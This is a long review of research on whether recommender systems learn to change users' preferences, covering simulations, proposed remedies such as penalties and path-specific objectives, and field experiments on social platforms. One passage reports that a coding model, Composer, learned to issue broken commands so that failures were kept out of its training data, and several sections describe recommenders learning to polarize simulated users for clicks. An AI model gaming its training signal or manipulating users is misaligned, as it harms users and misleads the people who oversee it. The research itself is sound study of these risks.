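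### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. The reader's interest in the top article's topic then rises by 0.003, and rescaling shrinks their other interests slightly. Their loyalty to the site also rises, by 0.03 times their interest in the top article, which makes readers of that type more likely to come back.

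The recommender learned to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers trained 20 learners with population-based training, selecting for accuracy every ten steps, and another 20 without it from the same random starting points. Selection made the learners accurate sooner, and it also made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and one type of reader usually came to dominate the site after a few hundred steps.

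The extra drift appeared only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Less accurate learners caused less drift with selection than without it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the revealed incentive. If so, small or badly trained recommenders could look harmless in tests that better ones would fail. But drift makes readers easier to predict, so the learners' accuracy is partly a result of drift as well as a condition for it.

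The recommender was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and it was told only which of the ten types a reader belonged to. It had no representation of anyone's beliefs, moods or motives. The prediction test had no people to model. The incentive to change users can therefore arise without human modeling or anything resembling a plan to manipulate. It requires only that changed users improve the score and that some part of the training process selects for the improvement. A detailed user model could still make a system better at acting on the incentive, for example by predicting which articles would change Ruth in particular.

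### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which stops learners from benefiting from the changes they cause. It places N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy at each step. In the game, an agent that cooperates now improves the position of the agent that takes its place, so selection favors the newcomer and cooperation loses its advantage.

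In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from producing agents that mostly cooperated. The main exception was small populations with frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection at every step.

Context swapping did not work on the simulated news site. All the copies began with the same readers, but those readers diverged as different learners influenced them, so good recommendations for one copy could be bad for another. Swapping mainly slowed learning in the systems without selection, and it had no clear effect on drift in the systems with selection. A real platform would face the same obstacle. Other researchers have instead tried adding a penalty to the training objective for shifting users' preferences.

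### Evidence from larger systems

The news simulation can't show that real readers drift, because Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated readers to drift. It tests whether selection increases that drift. Selection did so only when the site began with a fairly even mix of readers and the mix changed faster than their interests. The study also dates from 2020, and its network was much smaller than those in today's recommenders and assistants. Later work has examined parts of the argument in larger systems.

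In *SimUSER* (2025), language models played 50 film viewers who were recommended only action and horror films. The simulated viewers came to rate those genres more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and generally rated very different genres lower. This simulation is less artificial than one that changes users' interests by a fixed rule, but the models may have been reproducing descriptions of the exposure effect from their training data. The recommendations were also fixed in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a recommender would learn to cause the change.

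*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a live platform. A temporary campaign to promote social good changed how people used the platform, and the recommender learned from the new behavior. It then showed people a different mix of content, and their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. A deployed recommender can therefore turn a brief change in behavior into a lasting one. But the campaign caused the initial change, and the experiment measured engagement rather than what people cared about.

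The early stage of a language model's training, called pretraining, seems to offer less opportunity for such a loop. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this stage "consequence-blind" because the training text does not depend on anything the model does. This is no longer true when developers train a model on text that AI systems have produced, or on users' reactions to its answers.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a language model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back. In its mathematical model, N − 1 people and one language model try to estimate an unknown quantity. The language model gives each person's view a weight λ₁, and each person gives the language model's view a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 would mean trusting the other's view as much as one's own. People treat the language model's answer as independent evidence, although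 it contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain not to settle on the truth. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough, though people may trust a source less when it represents more people.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the diversity of the ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. The trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three model updates for which they had data, as the hypothesis predicts. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically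 significant. They describe the evidence as early and do not know why the drops occurred. What people type to a chatbot is an imperfect guide to their values. Even if the loop exists, it doesn't show that training rewards influence, since repeating users' opinions back to them would be enough to cause it.

Some developers now want assistants to learn continually from their users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed collection of real conversations, but recommends that deployed models keep learning from their own conversations. The company Cursor already does this with its coding model, Composer. It turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command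 to a software tool. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor corrected both rewards. Composer did not learn to change what users wanted in either case, but by issuing broken commands, it altered its own training data while deployed in a way that improved its score.

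Correlation, which played a part in the unit tests, also matters in training language models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a formula for how common a trait becomes when training rewards something else. If s measures the trait in an answer, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, the average level of the trait changes by the covariance of ω and s. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, and two of them flatter the user. Training multiplies the probabilities of the flattering answers by 1.3 and 1.1, and those of the others by 0.9 and 0.7. Flattery then rises from 50% of answers to 60%. This can happen even if the reward depends only on correctness, because the flattering answers may happen to be correct more often.

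Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters, trained on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much wrong suggestions changed its answers, and the formula closely matched the changes they observed over training. Following a suggestion is very different from changing a person, and a trait can spread this way without improving the score. But the result confirms that language models can acquire habits nobody chose to reward. None of these later studies repeated the central comparison from 2020 by training the same large system with and without an outer loop and measuring how much its users changed.

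Myopic training is still a common proposal for preventing unwanted influence. *MONA* (2025) uses it to stop agents from exploiting their rewards through multi-step plans. It rewards each action for how good it looks for the long run, regardless of the results that follow. The unit tests suggest this protection could fail if developers choose among the trained agents by their later results. Carroll and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. They agree that a shorter horizon prevents some influence, since a system can't learn a ten-step strategy if its training looks only five steps ahead. YouTube nevertheless explored longer horizons, partly to reduce the clickbait that myopic training can favor. Long-horizon training can reveal the incentive to change users without any outer loop, and researchers call the resulting behavior user tampering.

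## What do recommenders that plan ahead do to users in simulation?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a program trained to maximize clicks will change people's preferences so that they become more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) called this a bold and surprising claim. Testing it directly would mean letting an algorithm try to change real people's preferences. Researchers have instead simulated users whose preferences change by known rules and trained recommenders on them to see what the recommenders would learn to do.

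### A path through the user's interests

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) starts with an example of two students. A feed showed both of them the same three articles on student politics, and both clicked on all three. One clicked out of interest in politics, the other because they recognized friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of the two, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The next click therefore depends on the student's actual interests, which are not in the record. Kasirzadeh and Evans call these interests θ.

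They represent this in a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark decisions and rewards. Two kinds of path lead from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → record of clicks → reward
- recommendation → the user's interests (θ) → later clicks → later reward

Developers want the recommender to use the path through clicks alone, by showing people things they like. There is also a path through θ, the user's interests, because reading can change them. In this kind of diagram, a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. The recommender therefore has this incentive over θ, and it may be able to get more reward by changing its users' interests.

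Whether it would earn more depends on the users. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if some change in θ would raise the expected reward. They say a recommender "exploits" tampering if its trained policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. Neither definition requires harm, so winning listeners over to difficult music to keep them listening would also count.

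The argument applies to any learning algorithm, because the diagram doesn't specify one. But it depends on how far ahead the recommender plans, since the reward at the end of the path through θ always comes later than the recommendation. Developers can't remove the arrow from interests to recorded clicks, because a recommender with no record of how people responded could not learn what to show them.

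### Thirty political articles

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a learning algorithm would find the path. Their simulated feed offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Five users differ in how likely they are at the start to click on each kind:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
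| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Users' click probabilities change only when a left-wing user sees a right-wing article or a right-wing user sees a left-wing one. The simulation then multiplies the user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and co-authors, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

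Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which here estimated how many clicks each choice would bring over the rest of the session. Its only model of the user was six counts: how many articles from each source it had shown the user, and how many of those the user had clicked. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The "deep" versions common in industry might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering brought more clicks.

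The trained recommender followed a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which strengthened their preference for left-wing ones. It then showed mostly left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the rule leaves unchanged, got articles that matched their preferences. The recommender also used the three stages on users it had not been trained on, including some with more extreme views.

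A simplified calculation, with invented numbers for the pace of change, shows why starting with right-wing articles can bring more clicks. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles brings an expected 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose ten right-wing articles raise the user's interest in left-wing ones from 0.4 to 0.75, which takes growth of about 6.5% per article. Ten right-wing articles followed by 20 left-wing ones then bring an expected 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks.

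Showing the ten right-wing articles loses the feed 3 clicks, and each later article gains back 0.35, so the plan increases total clicks only if the session lasts for at least 19 articles. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this in their 2024 work on changing preferences, for a person who can change from one state to another but cannot change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a long enough planning horizon always creates an incentive to change the person.

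The recommender in the simulation gained little from its strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. That policy earned similar rewards, yet repeated training kept producing the three-stage strategy. They find this more concerning, because the recommender tampered with users even though an alternative did nearly as well. It could also be encouraging, since a company might be able to give up tampering without losing much. But the comparison is imperfect, because about a third of the crude policy's random articles would have come from the opposing side and polarized people by accident.

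Under the same invented growth rate, a user model helps the simulated feed more in satisfying people than in changing them. A feed with no information about individuals could show everyone 30 centrist articles and average 6.6 clicks per user. Showing everyone ten right-wing articles and then 20 left-wing ones would raise the average to about 9.1, because the gain from left-wing users would outweigh the loss from everyone else. A feed that knew each user's leaning from the start would average 10.8 clicks by serving existing tastes and 13.7 by using the ten-and-twenty plan on everyone but the centrist. The user model therefore adds about 4.2 clicks when the feed serves existing tastes, but it increases the gain from tampering only from about 2.5 clicks to 2.9.

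### Learning how preferences move

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote their own rule for how simulated users' preferences change. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues asked whether a company could instead learn such rules from ordinary click histories and use them to check a new recommender before releasing it.

The method trains a neural network on records of what a recommender offered each user and what the user chose. From the record so far, the network produces a probability distribution over the user's current preferences. A fixed formula turns this distribution into a prediction of the next choice. An item's probability of being chosen is proportional to its share of the items on offer multiplied by e^(βv), where v is the item's value to the user and β measures how consistently the user picks what they value. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choices users made.

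To forecast a new recommender's effects, the software lets it offer some items, draws a choice from the network's prediction, adds that choice to the record and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives an estimate of how users' preferences would change.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users so that they could check the estimates against the true preferences. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The users started near 130° and tended to drift towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

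The researchers made users' choices peak in consistency at two points on the circle, with a β of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. A user at 270° picks a perfect match about 55 times as often as an equally common item at a right angle to their taste. At 80°, the ratio is only 2.7. Users near 270° are therefore more predictable and yield more engagement. With a feed of random items, most users drifted towards 80°. Long-horizon training drove them towards 270°, and myopic training did so less strongly.

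A user whose preferences have moved from 130° to 270° may be delighted with an item at 270°, but its value under their original preferences is cos 140°, or about −0.77.

### Safe shifts and a penalty

Carroll and colleagues chose two kinds of preference shift that seemed unlikely to do much harm, called them "safe shifts", and penalized recommenders for straying from them. They didn't try to define which changes in preferences are good. One safe shift is no change at all, and the other is the "natural" drift under a random feed. The random-feed drift is a substitute for how preferences would develop in a person who could see all the available content and had full control over what they came to like, which nobody can observe.

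The penalized objective scores each item a user chooses three times and adds up the scores:

r(current preferences) + ν₁ · r(initial preferences) + ν₂ · r(natural preferences)

Here r is the item's value, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. Carroll and colleagues weighted all three scores equally. A recommender can still gain some reward by changing a user, but it loses reward to the extent that the original user would have valued the changed user's choices less.

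The table gives average totals over a simulated user's run, using the true rules for how users change.

| Training | Engagement (current preferences) | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

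Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but judged by users' initial preferences, the content they chose was worthless on balance. With the penalty, value by initial preferences rose to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% below the unpenalized long-horizon system and also below the myopic one. A company that compared only engagement would have no reason to use the penalty.

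The researchers then replaced the true rules with the learned ones, as a real company would have to. Long-horizon training with the penalty still worked well, scoring 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 on value by initial preferences. Using the learned rules to audit a finished system was less reliable. For the unpenalized long-horizon system, the audit estimated a value of 1.28 by initial preferences, but the true value was −0.08. The audit ranked the systems correctly but did not show that the unpenalized one had left users with content they would originally have disliked. The test was fairly easy, since half of the training data came from a recommender that behaved almost randomly, much like the feed that defines natural drift.

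This remedy requires a more detailed user model than an ordinary recommender has. To apply the penalty, software must infer from a user's recent behavior what they preferred before the recommender influenced them, then estimate what they would prefer now if they had seen random items instead. A rule requiring companies to delete old click histories would make both estimates harder. The same model predicts how a person will respond to any sequence of content, so it could also help an operator who wanted to change that person's preferences.

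Using someone's initial preferences as the baseline for judging a system can itself create a reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was unhappy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related safeguard, a budget that limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and in total, but this would limit teaching as well as manipulation.

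### Removing the reward for influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the reward for changing users instead of adding a penalty for it. They distinguish parts of the world that a system may control from "delicate" parts, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what outcome would be good and easy to do harm on purpose. A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action, so the system gains no reward through its effect on that part.

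In the political feed, the delicate part is the user's interests. If the default leaves them as they were, the ten-and-twenty plan scores 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9 clicks, while showing left-wing articles throughout scores 12, so tampering no longer gives the higher score. A penalty that added this score to the actual number of clicks would still narrowly favor tampering, by 16 + 9 = 25 to 12 + 12 = 24, unless it gave the original interests more weight.

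Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference between ignoring a causal path and preventing change with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short way. A recommender of this kind could also respond to an interest that Ruth had developed on her own, but it would have to detect that interest first. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this difficulty about a related proposal, which rewards a recommender according to a fixed model of the user's tastes. Under that proposal, someone who became interested in politics independently would still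 see little of it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had used to study auto-induced distributional shift. They kept the population-based training but scored each recommender by the clicks it would have received if readers' interests had followed a default course. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it because it made the recommenders more accurate.

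The drift continued because readers on this site become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they add that if the most interesting content for people with a certain outlook also happens to radicalize them, a recommender can radicalize them just by showing them what interests them most.

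The same reply applies to myopic training, which removes a recommender's incentive to influence users. Most of the influence on an ordinary feed may not depend on that incentive. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that many standard algorithms, including some that fit vectors to users' ratings, treat a person's preferences as fixed. These algorithms still influence the people whose preferences they estimate, as an unintended side effect. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic recommender had no incentive to change users' preferences, yet the value it achieved, judged by users' initial preferences, was less than a third of what the penalized long-horizon system achieved.

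Path-specific objectives are also hard to apply to people, and they too depend on a good model of the user. Designers need a correct causal diagram, some way to observe beliefs or interests, and a decision about which of them count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues counted readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty through good service. Beyond a single step, an experiment generally can't isolate the effect along one path, so designers have to estimate it in a simulation or rely on further assumptions.

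### Were the results built in?

The main objection to these studies is that their designers set up the simulations so that tampering would increase the recommender's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a rule under which opposing articles increase later clicks, and wrote that they wanted an environment where the effect could occur. Carroll and colleagues say they set up their simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that modeling choices strongly affect the results of such simulations in general.

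The political feed shows how sensitive the results can be to assumptions about how users react to opposing articles. In the simplified calculation, each opposing article raised a strong-left user's interest in their own side by about 6.5%, and tampering gained 4 clicks. If each article had half that effect, the best plan would show about five right-wing articles first and gain only 0.2 clicks. If opposing articles made people more moderate, showing them would waste space in the feed.

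The simulated users are also unusually passive. They never leave, hear about politics from anyone else or notice what the feed is doing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own opinions. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop having any direct effect on those opinions.

The objection weakens the simulations as evidence about real users, but it doesn't undermine their result about learning. The designers set up the simulations so that tampering would increase the recommender's reward, but they didn't tell it how to tamper or reward it for polarizing anyone. Q-learning discovered from clicks alone that it should show people articles they disliked, and it didn't do this to the centrist, on whom it would not have worked. If real people respond in a way that can be exploited, a capable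 enough long-horizon learner could discover this without anyone intending it to.

An operator could also train a recommender to change users deliberately. In the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage shifts in users' political beliefs. Sparr presents this as a future risk and does not argue that platforms were doing it or that the technology of the time allowed it.

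Real platforms plan ahead too, though usually less directly than the simulated recommenders. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses for its home feed, related images, search and notifications. The company wants people to keep coming back, but return visits are rare and hard to trace to any one recommendation. Reinforcement learning over such long periods also needs a lot of data and must choose among a huge number of items. Pinterest therefore looked for behavior within a session that predicts later visits, such as saving images or exploring related ones in depth, and its system rewards recommendations that lead to this behavior.

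To find these signals, the researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for what preceded an increase to at least three days a week. About 4% of them made that change. The system is therefore trained to produce a lasting change in how often people visit the site, which is different from changing their preferences for particular content, let alone their values. The reward would be the same whether a recommendation served an interest someone already had or created a new one.

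The reported gains from planning ahead are much smaller on a real platform than in the simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that live tests of YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender changed watch time by less than 1%, compared with the 31% rise in simulated engagement. The YouTube tests compared individual components with a system that was itself improving, so they don't measure everything that planning contributes. They also don't show whether the extra viewing came from people finding better videos or from changes in their tastes. Distinguishing the two requires studies that measure the users themselves.

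## Have recommender systems changed real people's views?

The simplest evidence about real users comes from ratings. When a film site asks users to rate something they have watched, it may show its own prediction beside the question. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues found that people tended to rate towards the prediction, even when it was wrong. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments on it in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), two of which had people rate television programs immediately after watching. They found that the shift in people's ratings was proportional to the distortion in the displayed rating.

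Suppose Ruth would have given a film 3 stars, but the site shows her a prediction of 4 and she gives it 3.4. The site's measured error falls from 1 star to 0.6, although its model of her taste has not improved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this steering. The distorted rating then goes into her user model, and Cosley and colleagues point out that opinions influenced by recommendations may be less useful for advising other people.

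None of this shows that anyone's taste changed, since Ruth could rate a program higher without choosing more programs like it the next week. Anchoring also doesn't require a user model, because inaccurate predictions influenced people too.

Most of the later field experiments measured political attitudes. A personalized feed combines a user model, which predicts what a person will do, with a ranking rule, which determines how the feed uses those predictions, such as by putting the likeliest click at the top. A chronological feed has neither and shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows, so an experiment that replaces a personalized feed with a chronological one can't show which part caused any change in attitudes.

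### Switching personalization off

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election. In one, Andrew Guess and co-authors studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them chronological feeds for three months. As Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the chronological feeds substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. The feeds had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes or on polarization.

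Brendan Nyhan and co-authors kept Facebook's user model but changed how the feed used it. In an experiment with about 23,000 people, they cut posts from like-minded sources by roughly a third, and attitudes again did not measurably change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists two further null results on Meta's platforms, from limiting reshared posts and from removing political advertisements.

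*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) objects that a chronological feed is still personalized, because people choose whom to follow. Participants in Meta's studies had also agreed to take part, so they may have differed from other users or behaved differently because they knew about the research.

Kalra's experiment comes closest to removing only the user model. It ran from February to December 2023 on an Indian video and image platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. The platform represents each person's tastes as a vector and uses it to rank posts. For 2 million randomly chosen users, Kalra had the platform replace that vector with random numbers drawn from around the average user's vector. The ranking software worked as before, but it now showed these users something like an average user's feed. Another 6 million users kept their own vectors. The main analysis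 covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi-language service.

People liked the new feed less. In the first month, they spent 35% less time on the platform, down about two and a half hours from nearly seven. They also saw 27% fewer toxic posts, meaning posts that an automated classifier scored as abusive, many of them aimed at India's Muslim minority. Yet when Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 users, those with random vectors and those with their own had indistinguishable political attitudes. The survey was precise enough to rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

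Behavior also responded only weakly to changes in exposure. The fifth of users who had previously seen the least toxic content now saw about 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, but did not share more of them. Users overall became 18% more likely to share a toxic post they saw. Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes mostly determine what they do. A model fitted to the data implies that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% cuts sharing by only 0.16%.

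This experiment is the best field evidence on what a user model adds, and it counts against a large effect. But the participants had already been using a personalized feed, so it tested whether removing the user model would reverse any influence, not whether a user model has influence. The users with the most toxic feeds also reported spending more time on other apps, where other recommenders may have shown them similar material. Finally, the survey could have failed to detect a difference of 4 percentage points, which would be 8 million people out of 200 million users.

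### Switching an algorithm on

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to either a chronological feed or one selected by X's algorithm for about seven weeks. Users could normally choose between the two at the time, and roughly three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed. For them, the experiment measured the effect of switching the algorithm off, and for the remaining 1,206 it measured the effect of switching it on.

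Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. People whose algorithm was switched on were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with, or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

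The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed them more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations, and some of them began to follow conservative activists. Those accounts stay in a person's chronological feed even if the platform turns off the algorithm and deletes its model of that person. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds by 9 percentage points. These lasting follows could also explain why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no visible effect.

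But people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who had kept the default. The result held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the user model, because switching the algorithm on introduced the user model, the ranking rule, and posts from accounts users didn't follow all at once. Some of the effect probably came from a general tilt toward conservative posts rather than from tailoring. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content shown to Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% of that shown to Republicans and independents. The algorithm did tailor posts by activists, promoting those from each user's own side more strongly. Democrats' views hardly changed, and the shift came mainly from Republicans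 and independents.

### Keeping the user model and changing the ranking

Other researchers have left the platform's user model alone and changed only the order of the posts. An earlier study of Twitter (now X) suggested which posts to move. Pandey and Milli describe how, over two weeks in February 2023, 806 users rated the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that the algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. The study recorded reactions to individual tweets, so it could not show whether the feeling lasted.

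*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users. Browser software moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up the feed for some people and down for others, without removing any. The researchers measured feelings towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts became about 2 points colder, and those who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the effect came from one category of content and does not support the general claim that algorithms polarize people.

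Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X in an experiment that ran for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts while demoting insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 reputable sources on topics that interested the person. On average, the five alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 points on the thermometer, as people became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. A broader index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

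The effect on polarization is tiny, and the statistical evidence for it is not strong. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold for significance about 40% of the time. But all five alternatives had effects in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. With the changed ranking, people also reported slightly worse experiences and spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, though more on X.

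Researchers have more control on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned 2,000 politically committed Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed was chronological. The other two started with posts similar to ones the person had engaged with before, then ranked them differently. One favored engagement, while the other demoted toxic posts and people who posted very often, and promoted constructive discussion. Comparing the last two feeds comes close to isolating the effect of the ranking rule.

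Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained far more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one, particularly after the election. People's own political positions did not become detectably more extreme, but their beliefs about other people changed. Brady and colleagues found that after the election, users of the engagement feed rated the hostility between the parties about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The alternative ranking rule helped people judge more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, but it did not significantly change how much hostility they perceived.

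The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Only 13.6% of the Bluesky participants ever engaged with a toxic post, so most had little such behavior to change. By contrast, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found an effect on posting intentions in four laboratory studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were, which influenced their intentions to post such content.

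The table shows which part of the feed each experiment changed.

| Experiment | User model | Ranking rule | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | Removed | Removed | None detected |
| Kalra | Replaced with a random vector | Kept | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | Removed | Removed | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | Added | Added | 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views |
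| Piccardi and colleagues | Kept | Changed | About 2 points warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Kept | Changed | Gap between feelings towards the parties 1.5 points smaller |
| Brady and colleagues, two algorithmic feeds compared | Kept | Changed | No significant change in perceived hostility |

Two of the experiments that changed only the ranking affected attitudes, and the one that changed only the user model did not. This suggests that the content a feed promotes to everyone may influence attitudes more than its model of each user does. The comparison is rough because the studies took place in different countries and measured different attitudes.

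### What the null results leave open

A null result means any effect was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Suppose a feed shifts attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations every two months. If the shifts kept adding up, they would reach 0.6 standard deviations after five years. But a two-month experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the first shift, unless it reduced noise by adjusting for people's earlier answers.

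Nobody knows whether such shifts would accumulate over time. Stray and colleagues think their six-month study was long enough to measure the stable effect of a new ranking, because people usually adjust to platform changes within about three months. That estimate comes from industry experience and may apply better to how people use a feed than to what they believe. In its account of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer.

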